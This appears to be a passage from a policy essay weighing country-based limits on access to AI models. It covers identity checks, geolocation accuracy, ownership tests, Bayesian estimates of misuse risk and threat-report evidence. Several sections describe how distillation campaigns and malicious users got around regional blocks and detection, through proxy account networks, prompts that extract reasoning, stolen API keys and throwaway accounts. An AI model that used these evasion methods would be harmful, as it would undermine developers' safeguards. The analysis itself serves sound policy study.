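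Part of that statement is commercial, since Anthropic worries that the excluded companies could "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. A developer may decline to help its rivals, but not wanting to help them does not show that they are dangerous.

The 2025 ownership rule was meant to cover overseas entities, but it has not been easy to enforce either. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was stepping up detection.

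### Distillation by competitors

Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to copy the abilities of another company's model for a fraction of the cost of developing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

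Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training examples in bulk. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its scores could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusation, asked where standard industry practice begins. In June 2026, Anthropic also accused Alibaba-affiliated entities of distillation on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing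 Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

All three campaigns reported in February got around an existing regional restriction, since Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China. The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. 16 million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

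Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, and shares what it learns with other developers and cloud providers. It can do this without knowing a user's country. EconoTimes reported that, since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has reviewed third-party services that give users direct access to its models, and that these services must investigate suspected violations.

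The risk of distillation would justify a ban on using a model's outputs to train a competing one, and perhaps a refusal to serve rival laboratories. It is not a reason to refuse a Chinese hospital, and a country rule would not stop a rival in France or California. The best argument for a broader limit is that it is easier to enforce. If a developer doesn't offer service in China, it can close an account there without having to prove what the user did with the answers. The limit may also have deterred some laboratories, but the known campaigns can't be used to estimate how many, because they are the ones the limit failed to stop.

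The argument is weaker still for security access programs. The reported campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which are abilities of the public models. A network of 20,000 fake accounts is also much harder to run if each one needs an approved person behind it. OpenAI, for instance, lets an individual verify only one account or organization for its API. But a successful copy could do more harm. Anthropic points out that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if a laboratory published the weights of a model distilled from a specialized security model, attackers everywhere could use it.

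### Identity checks that do not work in some countries

OpenAI comes closest to giving this reason when it attributes Daybreak's unavailability to its "identity-verification and eligibility requirements". Neither its overview of the program nor its troubleshooting page lists the regions where Daybreak is available. The API's supported-country list does not identify those regions either, because Daybreak is not available everywhere ChatGPT is.

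The reference to eligibility explains little, because being in an available region may itself be an eligibility requirement. OpenAI's published conditions for individuals do not mention country. The "risk considerations" it weighs could include country, but OpenAI does not say so.

The reference to identity verification is more informative. A check can fail because the provider does not recognize a type of document or cannot reliably detect forgeries of it. Biometric Update reports that Persona, OpenAI's provider, screened OpenAI's users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists across more than 220 countries and territories, but a name's absence from those lists does not show that the passport is real.

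A developer may also reject a document that it could check. For API verification, OpenAI requires a physical government ID from a supported country. Because OpenAI uses the country list to determine which documents it accepts, difficulty checking documents cannot explain the list. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asked whether a Russian ID disqualifies its holder even outside Russia. The thread contains no official answer, but another user had found a category for Russian internal passports in the database of Persona, the verification provider. If Persona can read these passports, OpenAI would need a different reason to refuse them.

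It is hard to tell from failed attempts alone what caused them. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi asked OpenAI for help with verification for its cybersecurity program. The thread mentions about ten attempts with an ID card and a passport, and someone wonders whether the program is limited to certain regions, although Saudi Arabia is on the supported list. Another participant passed verification on an iPhone after having problems on Windows and Android, so the device may have been the cause.

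If the documents are the obstacle, the restriction should end as soon as the developer can vet someone by another method. OpenAI already vets organizations through a business check, so a limit based only on personal ID cards should not affect a company that passes it. OpenAI does not say whether companies in the unavailable regions can apply. An individual who is refused cannot find out much more by asking, because OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a result.

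Identity checks can also enforce a rule that the developer has given no reason for. Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) says that access from an unsupported area or unauthorized resale can lead to a check. Some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they submitted Chinese passports, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs. These are self-reports, and Anthropic may have had other grounds for the closures. But its published rules concern location and ownership, so if it closed accounts because of a passport alone, it was applying a nationality rule that the reasons for those rules do not support.

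### Local regulation

A country's own laws can make a service unlawful or costly to offer there, for instance by requiring a licence or local data storage. (The developer's duties under its home country's sanctions and export controls are a separate matter.) Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cites a particular foreign law in the cases above, though Anthropic does mention "regulatory" risks.

A legal reason would justify a limit by location for as long as the law stays in force, however trustworthy the user is. The limit doesn't need to stop dangerous people elsewhere, provided the developer does not present it as a security measure. But a law about services offered inside a country is no reason to refuse that country's citizens in Canada, or the Canadian subsidiary of one of its companies.

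A restriction that mentions a country may not concern the user's location. OpenAI notes that its model GPT-6.1 Terra does not support "UAE inference residency", in which the computing takes place in the United Arab Emirates. It adds that this does not restrict users based on their physical location. An engineer in Dubai can therefore tell that the limit does not affect her unless her employer requires local computing. OpenAI gives no reason for this restriction either, but it does make clear whom the restriction affects, which it has not done for Daybreak's regions.

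### Gradual rollout with limited staff or computing capacity

A new program may limit access by region because it has too few people to review applications or too little computing capacity to serve everyone who qualifies. OpenAI describes access to Daybreak as "limited and approval-based" and says it may add regions. Both statements are consistent with a gradual rollout, but OpenAI does not mention a shortage of staff or computing capacity, and outsiders should not assume one.

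Scarcity can explain why a program admits 200 organizations instead of 2,000, but not why it admits them only from certain countries. The developer needs a further fact to justify the regional limit, such as that none of its reviewers can read Vietnamese business records. A general shortage of computing capacity will seldom justify it, because a request from Nairobi takes about as much computing as the same request from Boston. If places are scarce, the developer could instead admit the applicants whose work would protect the most people, wherever those applicants are.

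Even a well-vetted applicant may have to wait under such a limit, which is reasonable if the wait has an end. But a limit meant to be temporary can last for years without anyone having to defend it. A developer can guard against this by publishing a review date, or the condition for opening the next region, such as hiring a reviewer who knows the language. If the condition is met and the country is still excluded, the developer either has another, unstated reason or has forgotten to change the rule.

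## Deciding what counts as being from a region

A developer with a clear reason for restricting a country still has to decide which applicants count as being from there. "Region" can mean at least seven things, each of which is checked differently and leads to different errors.

| Measure | How a developer checks it | Can wrongly exclude | Can wrongly admit | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Looks up the connection in a location database | Residents on a trip abroad | Visitors, and people whose traffic passes through another country | Can change in minutes |
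| Phone or payment country | Reads the country code or the card's issuing country | Migrants who kept an old number or card | People who moved away and kept theirs | Often outlasts a move |
| Residence | Asks for a recent bill, bank statement or lease | Lodgers with no bills in their own name | People who have just left | Months to years |
| Country that issued the ID | Scans the document | Emigrants whose only ID is from their old country | Emigrants' opposite case: people who returned home but hold a valid foreign permit | Until the document expires |
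| Nationality | Reads a passport or asks | People who emigrated decades ago | People with an undeclared second citizenship | Often lifelong |
| Company seat | Consults registration records | Local branches of foreign companies | Local subsidiaries under foreign control | Usually years |
| Majority ownership | Traces shareholders through registries | Subsidiaries that the parent cannot in fact direct | Firms that a minority owner controls | Can change with one sale |

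### Locating users by network address

Every internet connection has a network address, and commercial databases assign blocks of these addresses to places. A check based on these databases depends on where the user is when connecting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, someone who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one. The error can persist after the traveller returns home, and OpenAI advises clearing the browser's cookies, so something besides the current address apparently matters too.

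The databases seldom get the country wrong for ordinary connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, and each database put fewer than 1% in the wrong country. The true positions came from measurement devices whose operators report coordinates and from schools with GPS records.

The databases were much less accurate at pinpointing locations. They were off by more than 100 km for 66–72% of observations in Africa and 53–61% in Asia, compared with 9–20% in Europe. The median error was 179–207 km on mobile networks and 3–16 km on fixed ones. A database assigns one location to a whole block of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks contained users more than 100 km apart. These errors hardly matter for a rule about whole countries, since the estimated location is usually still in the right country. They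 matter more if a rule divides a country, as OpenAI's list may do when it includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

The country errors were also concentrated in a few networks. Two of the databases placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States. One percent of the sample is about 373 observations, so this group made up at least two-fifths of each database's country errors. A developer could have a low average error rate and still misplace nearly everyone who uses a particular satellite service.

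Nabi and colleagues also removed addresses that appeared at more than one site, to filter out shared addresses and virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites see the server's address instead of the user's. Many employers require one. The 1% figure therefore doesn't cover VPN users, who are probably common among security professionals.

*Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) looked at IP addresses that are hard to place. Among those whose location it corrected, geolocation databases had put about 30% in the wrong country. Because these were difficult cases, the rate shouldn't be applied to all users.

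Even VPN users may not know which country their traffic appears to come from. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that 48 of 221 commercial VPN servers in one experiment, and 15 of 118 in another, were outside the country the provider claimed. When an account is resold, the developer may see only the reseller's address and payment details, which reveal little about the person using it.

A network address is more useful for recognizing a known customer than for working out a user's country. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires an organization's outgoing address to be on a list of approved addresses, which ties requests to that organization's network without guessing a country.

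### Phone, payment and residence

OpenAI blocks people who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. It also does not support changing the phone number on an account, so the number may show where someone lived when they signed up. These checks take little effort, but they can wrongly place a migrant in the country she left.

Residence is closer to what most people mean by living somewhere, but proving it takes more paperwork. Sumsub is a company that verifies identities, and its *Supported documents and countries* lists leases, utility bills and bank statements among the documents it accepts. Bills and statements must be no more than three months old. A student who rents a room in a shared flat may have no bill in her name, and someone who emigrated last month may still have a valid bill from their old address.

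Where an account was created can also outweigh where its owner lives now. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason the company may ban an account after verification. Someone who opened an account in Tehran and then moved to Berlin could therefore lose it despite now living in a supported country.

### What verification firms can read

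Verification firms advertise wide coverage. Sumsub claims to cover more than 14,000 identity and address documents from over 220 countries and territories, while Entrust's *Global ID Verification* lists 2,500 documents from over 195 countries. Persona's *Government ID* advertises coverage of more than 200 countries. These totals do not show how often the checks reject genuine documents, and a country can count as covered even if only one type of ID works there.

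Amazon's *Accepted IDs for Identity Verification*, which applies to its developer accounts, lists a passport as the only accepted ID for 41 of its 54 African entries. San Marino is the only one of its 44 European entries with that limit. A Zambian without a passport therefore cannot verify their identity, although Zambia is a supported country, while a Kenyan can use a national ID card.

Amazon does not support Iran, but Sumsub accepts the Iranian passport and national ID card. A developer that rejects Iranian documents therefore cannot say that no verification firm handles them, though its own supplier might not handle them.

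The developer also decides which IDs to accept from among those its supplier can read. Persona's *Government ID Verification* says that each client sets the accepted types for each country, which it calls "a coverage decision". Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona. According to Persona's *Where can I see a coverage map*, only customers with a current plan or program can see its maps of supported countries. A rejected applicant therefore cannot look up whether Persona could not check her ID or the developer chose not to accept it.

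OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, but this need not exclude emigrants. *API Organization Verification* accepts residence permits and employment authorization cards as well as passports, so an Iranian living in Germany could probably use her German permit. The page also says that the ID must come from "your country's government", which could mean an emigrant's country of citizenship or country of residence. The sensible reading is country of residence, since governments issue residence permits to foreigners.

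### How the law counts nationality

A rule based on nationality also has to define nationality. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally determines which country they count as being from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom. The Bureau treats a release of technology to him as a transfer to the UK, even while he is visiting Germany or the United States. If someone's status is unclear, the Bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

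Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the separate US rules on arms exports, known as ITAR, count every country where a person holds or has held citizenship. In an example from the law firm WSGR, a Haitian who becomes a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the Export Administration Regulations but both Canadian and Haitian under ITAR. In 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting former citizenships.

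An Iranian with a temporary student permit in Germany still counts as Iranian under either set of rules. If she later obtains permanent residence there, the Export Administration Regulations will generally treat her as German, but a developer that checks only her passport would miss the change. Asking people about their nationality can also be unlawful. WSGR warns of conflicts with anti-discrimination and human rights laws in Australia, Canada and the European Union.

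### Company seat and ownership

Where a company is based is fairly easy to check against public records, but even this measure needs a definition. OpenAI asks for a "registered or operating address". The two can be in different countries, and neither shows who controls the company.

Ownership reflects control more closely but is harder to establish. Persona has a separate map of the jurisdictions where it can obtain ownership data and the registries that supply it. The calculation can also be ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a French firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the French firm, but it has a majority at each step and can probably direct the firm. A 50% threshold alone could count the French firm as Chinese-owned or not, depending on the method, which is one reason Anthropic's ownership rule uses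 broader wording about control.

Legal ownership tests may also change. In September 2025, BIS issued what DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the 50% Affiliates Rule, which extends controls on listed companies to their affiliates. That November, BIS suspended the rule for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A developer that borrows a legal test for its own terms should decide in advance whether to follow such changes.

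### Four applicants and seven answers

Consider four invented applicants:

- An Iranian doctoral student lives in Berlin on a student permit and attends a public university. Her phone and bank card are German.
- A US citizen works in Hanoi for the Vietnamese subsidiary of an American software company. She has a Vietnamese phone and an American credit card.
- A French firm has French staff and a French administrator, but a Chinese company owns 60% of it.
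- A Kenyan contractor lives in Nairobi and tests software for an American-owned US bank, sometimes through the bank's network. The bank pays for his account.

The table applies OpenAI's supported-country list, which includes Germany and France but not Iran or China, to the student and the French firm. The list also includes Vietnam and Kenya, so the American and the Kenyan would pass every test under it. The table therefore applies a stricter, US-only rule to them.

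| Measure | Iranian student (supported list) | US citizen in Vietnam (US only) | French firm (supported list) | Kenyan contractor (US only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Germany: pass | Vietnam: fail | France: pass | Kenya: fail; through the bank's US network: pass |
| Phone or payment | Germany: pass | Phone: fail; card: pass | France: pass | Phone: fail; bank's payment: pass |
| Residence | Germany: pass | Vietnam: fail | France, for staff: pass | Kenya: fail |
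| Country that issued the ID | Iranian passport: fail; German permit: pass | United States: pass | France, for the administrator: pass | Kenya: fail |
| Nationality | Iran: fail | United States: pass | France, for the administrator: pass | Kenya: fail |
| Company seat | Germany, for the university: pass | Vietnam: fail | France: pass | United States, for the bank: pass |
| Majority ownership | Germany, for the university: pass | United States: pass | China: fail | United States, for the bank: pass |

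The developer rejects all four applicants if it requires them to pass all seven measures, and admits all four if one pass is enough. Adding checks "to be safe" therefore makes the rule stricter, and the developer may not notice.

The French firm passes six tests, so a developer worried about Chinese control would find a problem only by checking the firm's ownership. The Kenyan's result depends largely on whether he or the bank is the applicant. Even an exemption for the bank might not cover him. The exemption Commerce granted for Mythos 5 in June 2026 covered approved organizations' foreign employees, and a contractor may not count as an employee.

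### Where the user is and where the model runs

A request from Berlin can go to a data center in Virginia, so limiting where a model runs is different from limiting where its users are. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes data residency, which governs where OpenAI stores content, from inference residency, which governs where the model runs. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* lists Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates as places to which a customer can restrict inference.

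OpenAI's limit on GPT-6.1 Terra in the Emirates applies only to inference residency, which is where the model runs. Someone in Dubai may therefore use Terra if it runs elsewhere, but a colleague in Berlin cannot use it through a workspace that requires it to run in the Emirates.

Moving the computing does not change who the customer is, either. The French firm would still have a Chinese parent even if it kept all its processing in Europe. The US chip rule of November 2026 addresses this with a headquarters test. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

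### Matching the measure to the reason

The rule for choosing is to use the measure that matches the stated reason:

- **A government can compel the company:** use ownership and control, together with the company's seat. The French firm fails, but the student's nationality is irrelevant.
- **The developer cannot check a document:** use the country that issued that document, and accept another one if it works. The student can show her German permit.
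- **Local law prevents the service:** use current location or residence, whichever the law specifies. A Vietnamese restriction could cover the American in Hanoi without covering a Vietnamese citizen in Boston.
- **The applicant may work for a hostile state:** check the employer and the work directly. None of the seven measures does this, though the employer's ownership may help.
- **The applicant may copy the model, or capacity is short:** none of the seven fits.

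The other measures can still serve as evidence. If the student says she lives in Berlin but logs in from Tehran for a week, she may be visiting her parents. If she logs in from Tehran every day for six months, the developer has a reason to ask where she lives.

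## Estimating how much location says about the risk of misuse

After deciding how to measure where applicants come from, a developer still has to estimate how much location reveals about their intentions. Attackers may well be more common among applicants from some countries than others. Whether that justifies excluding a country depends on how rare attackers are overall, how many of them other checks catch, and how many would disguise their location.

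### Bayes' rule and an invented example

The base rate is the share of applicants who intend misuse. Written as odds, it compares malicious applicants with legitimate ones, so one attacker among 200 applicants gives odds of 1 to 199. Bayes' rule shows how the odds change when the developer learns where an applicant comes from:

odds after learning the location = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a location is the share of malicious applicants who come from there, divided by the share of legitimate applicants who do. If the ratio is 1, knowing that an applicant comes from that location doesn't change the estimated risk of misuse.

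In a hypothetical example, an access program has 10,000 applicants. Region A has 8,000 of them, of whom 8 are malicious, and region B has 2,000, of whom 10 are malicious. Region B accounts for 10 of the 18 malicious applicants (55.6%) and 1,990 of the 9,982 legitimate ones (19.9%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Before considering location, the odds that an applicant is malicious are 18 to 9,982, or about 1 to 555. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 to 199 for an applicant from region B.

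Of the applicants from B, 99.5% are legitimate, so a ban on B would exclude 199 legitimate people for each malicious one, and the eight attackers from A would still get in. The ban could still sound sensible, because the developer could truthfully say that applicants from B are five times as likely to be malicious as applicants from A, or that B supplies a fifth of the applicants and more than half of the attackers.

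Suppose the developer also vets every applicant, and the vetting stops 80% of malicious applicants and 3% of legitimate ones. Failing the vetting has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.03, or about 27, so it is much stronger evidence than location. Vetting turns away about 21 legitimate people for every malicious one.

If the developer then bans B as well, the ban can take credit only for the two malicious applicants from B whom vetting missed. It still excludes the 1,930 legitimate ones who passed, or about 965 per malicious applicant. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

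| Situation | Malicious applicants the ban stops | Legitimate applicants it excludes | Legitimate per malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on B without vetting | 10 | 1,990 | 199 |
| Ban on top of vetting | 2 | 1,930 | 965 |
| Ban on top of vetting; half of B's malicious applicants appear to come from A | 1 | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Ban on top of vetting; vetting stops only 20% of B's malicious applicants | 8 | 1,930 | 241 |
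| Ban on top of vetting; 10% of B's applicants are malicious | 40 | 1,746 | 44 |

Good vetting makes a ban harder to justify, because it leaves fewer attackers for the ban to stop. A ban is also harder to justify if people can hide where they are, since attackers have more reason to do so than honest applicants. Ordinary errors in locating people would weaken the ban further. The case for a ban is much stronger if vetting works badly on attackers from B, or if a large share of B's applicants are attackers.

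### When a ban pays

Let H be the average harm from admitting one malicious applicant, and C the average loss from excluding one legitimate applicant. A ban does more good than harm if

H ÷ C > legitimate applicants excluded ÷ malicious applicants stopped

The right-hand side is the last column of the table. In the main case, the ban is worthwhile only if admitting an attacker does more than 965 times as much harm as excluding a defender. If excluding a defender costs $2,000 (another invented figure), the average attacker would have to do more than $1.93 million of harm. If 10% of B's applicants are malicious, that threshold falls to about $87,000.

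H should include only the harm that access makes possible. It excludes damage an attacker could also do with an open-weight model, and damage the developer's monitoring would prevent. But H is an average, so a few disasters can dominate it. If one attacker in a hundred would use the tool to cause $500 million of damage, H is at least $5 million even if the other 99 cause none, and the ban pays off at a threshold of 965.

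A developer therefore can't rule out a ban just because the percentage of attackers is small, or justify one just because the likelihood ratio is high. The developer also has to estimate the harm, and anyone who supports a ban should be willing to say roughly how large they think it is.

### The origins named in threat reports

Few real figures are available to replace the invented ones. Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe misuse they have detected and stopped.

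Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and European governments, and a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Anthropic identifies the others mainly by language. Two were Russian-speaking groups, one of which also spoke Ukrainian. A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, and another French speaker belonged to a group of criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters.

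The same report covers other kinds of misuse. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports six cases of people writing software for conventional weapons, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes surveillance by people linked to three governments.

OpenAI names some of the same countries. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes scams that very likely originated in Cambodia, a propaganda network linked to Russia, and several operations from China. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), adds two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, one of which blamed data centers for rising electricity prices.

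Google's findings are the most relevant to a security access program. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to find vulnerabilities. One group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Google also found criminals preparing a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes they developed the exploit with an AI model other than its own Gemini. Google does not say where those criminals were based.

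| Source | Kind of misuse | Origins or languages named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Cyber operations | Russia; Changsha in China; Russian, Ukrainian and French speakers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Influence operations (nine cases) | Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa, Europe |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Weapons software (six cases) | China (three), Russia (two), Yemen (one) |
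| Anthropic, September 2026 | Government surveillance | Mali, China, Iran |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Scams, influence operations, social engineering | Cambodia, China and Russia, among others |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Influence operations | China (two clusters) |
| Google, May 2026 | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | China, North Korea; criminals of unstated origin |

China and Russia recur in the reports of three companies with different products and users, which is some evidence that state-linked misuse is concentrated in a few countries. It is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because the companies are all American and share threat intelligence. Anthropic also warns that the cases it reports are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

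The reports also don't show who applies to access programs. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so its cyber cases all involve models that anyone in a supported country could use. People willing to submit a passport and describe their employer may be very different from the people in those cases.

### The World Cybercrime Index

A broader measure comes from people who investigate cybercriminals for a living. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, invited 245 specialists to take part in a survey, and 92 completed it between March and October 2021. The respondents considered five types of profit-driven cybercrime and could name up to five countries as major sources of each. They then rated each country they had named from 1 to 10 for the impact of its cybercrime and for the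 professionalism and technical skill of its offenders. For each type of crime, a country's score is

average rating × (experts who named the country ÷ 92) × 10

A country could score 100 only if every expert named it and gave it full marks. The overall score combines the five types in a similar way. These are the ten highest-ranked countries, with their scores for three of the types:

| Rank | Country | Overall | Technical products and services | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
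|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 21.7 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | Brazil | 8.9 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
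| 10 | India | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.8 |

The index supports the view that cybercrime is concentrated in certain countries and that these countries specialize in particular types of it. The categories most relevant to a developer of security tools are technical products (including malware) and attacks and extortion (including ransomware). Nigeria ranks high overall mostly because of scams, and an exploit-writing model is seldom much use for those.

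But the index does not estimate the chance that an applicant is malicious. Its formula doesn't divide by population or by the number of security professionals, so a large country can score highly even if very few of its people are criminals. An American developer that excluded the top four countries would exclude the United States. It would also exclude Ukraine, where the Russian group in Anthropic's report scanned the systems of more than two dozen government organizations.

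The index also leaves out state actors, the main reason people give for excluding particular countries, although Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that some states protect criminals or work with them. The researchers asked where offenders are based rather than what passports they hold, so the ranking is not evidence for restricting access by nationality. Most of the experts came from Europe and North America, and only three came from South America.

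*Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* used a different method. It located network addresses associated with cybercrime and found the highest numbers in North America and Europe, with high-income regions hosting the majority. Bruce and colleagues explain that such results differ from theirs because a criminal in Romania can send spam through hijacked computers in the United States. The addresses therefore show where the machines are, which may be far from the criminals who control them.

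### Why counts of banned accounts are not base rates

Using the number of cases from each country in the threat reports as a measure of risk has three problems.

#### The number of users is missing

Suppose that 30% of the accounts a developer bans for hacking come from one country. If 30% of legitimate users also come from there, the likelihood ratio is 1 and location doesn't help predict misuse. If only 3% do, the ratio is 10. Estimating the ratio therefore requires data on legitimate users as well as bans.

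Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only cases with enough detail for a full assessment, and gives neither the accounts' countries nor the total number of users. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but also gives no total for comparison.

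The missing number is hardest to estimate for the countries that matter most. OpenAI blocks China, so ordinary Chinese users who reach ChatGPT through VPNs have good reason to hide their location. OpenAI identifies the Chinese propagandists by investigating them, but nobody investigates a student in Wuhan who uses a VPN for homework help. The Chinese users OpenAI knows about are therefore disproportionately malicious.

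Accounts are also a poor way to count people. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to his code, then abandoned it for a new one. He could appear in the statistics as dozens of Russian speakers. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran his campaign on stolen API keys so that his traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners, and a simple count by account would assign his misuse to their countries.

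#### Detection is uneven

Investigators find more misuse where they look harder or have better information. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reports that the company found accounts potentially linked to North Korea after a tip from an industry partner. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. An attacker from a country that no such researchers follow is less likely to be counted in the figures.

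Uneven detection can make regions with the same risk look very different. Suppose applicants from A and B are equally likely to be malicious, but investigators catch half of B's attackers and a tenth of A's. Judged by bans, B will look five times as dangerous as A, which is the entire difference between the regions in the invented example.

The developer could correct for this by auditing a random sample of approved users and checking them equally carefully whatever their country. Similarly, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues in *Minority Report* (2011) that the prison population will reflect the people who commit crimes only if the police choose whom to investigate at random. Otherwise the statistics partly reflect earlier decisions about where to look, and using them to direct further policing makes the distortion worse.

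Even a perfect audit would leave a lot of uncertainty, because malicious applicants are rare. If a developer knew that 8 applicants from A and 10 from B were malicious, the underlying risk in B could still be anywhere from about 2 to 15 times that in A, because such small counts vary by chance. A small program could take years to accumulate enough cases to narrow the range.

#### Attribution is uncertain

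Companies often infer an attacker's country from indirect clues. In one case from OpenAI's February report, people used accounts to write emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI thought the operators were probably in mainland China because they wrote in simplified characters and worked mainland business hours. The inference is reasonable, but someone else could easily imitate these habits.

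Sometimes the clues do not distinguish between neighbouring countries. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts that worked on malware at hours consistent with the time zones of China and Korea. The activity resembled known North Korean operations, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute it to North Korea. Another case study in the series, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), links several accounts to Russian-speaking criminals through posts on a Telegram channel, but this link does not show which country the criminals live in. Russian is widely spoken outside Russia, including in Ukraine, most of which has access to OpenAI's services.

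The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* examined fraudulent applications for remote jobs that resembled North Korean schemes. OpenAI could not determine the applicants' locations or nationalities, and thought that some contractors working for the core group might be in the United States. A researcher who records this case under "North Korea" may correctly identify who benefits but get the user's location wrong, which is what a location rule depends on.

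### What happens when attackers adapt

The calculation so far treats the number of attackers in each region as fixed, apart from those who disguise their location. But attackers can learn a rule and adapt to it. Work on airport security and policing, mostly from the 2000s, examines this problem in detail.

#### Finding someone whom the profile misses

In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Chakrabarti and Strauss studied a US system called CAPS, which scored airline passengers so that staff could search the riskiest ones more thoroughly. A terrorist group can get around such a system without knowing how it scores passengers. The group sends its members on harmless flights, sees whom the staff pick out, and repeats this until it finds someone who consistently gets through. It then sends that person on the real attack.

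In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it chooses them all at random, any attacker has an 8% chance of a thorough search. If it instead chooses 6% for their high risk scores and 2% at random, an attacker who reliably gets a low score has only a 2% chance of one. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search catches an attacker 75% of the time and an ordinary search 25% of the time. The chance of arrest is then 29% with random selection, but with profiling it falls to 26% as the number of successful test flights grows.

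Since the real scores were secret, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated several possible distributions, running 7,000 simulated attacks for each combination of distribution and number of test flights. After four unflagged flights, the profile did worse than random selection. The exact result depends on their assumptions, including that passengers' scores follow a bell curve, but the argument holds as long as the profile misses at least one member of the group.

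A country rule saves attackers most of this work, because developers publish their supported-country lists. A criminal group with members in Russia and Germany immediately knows who should apply. But a failed application to an access program is riskier for attackers than a harmless flight, because it can give the developer a name, a photo of an ID, and perhaps a link to other applicants. The developer can make testing even harder by randomly selecting applicants from every country for thorough checks, instead of spending all its effort on the suspect ones.

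#### Attackers whom the profile neglects

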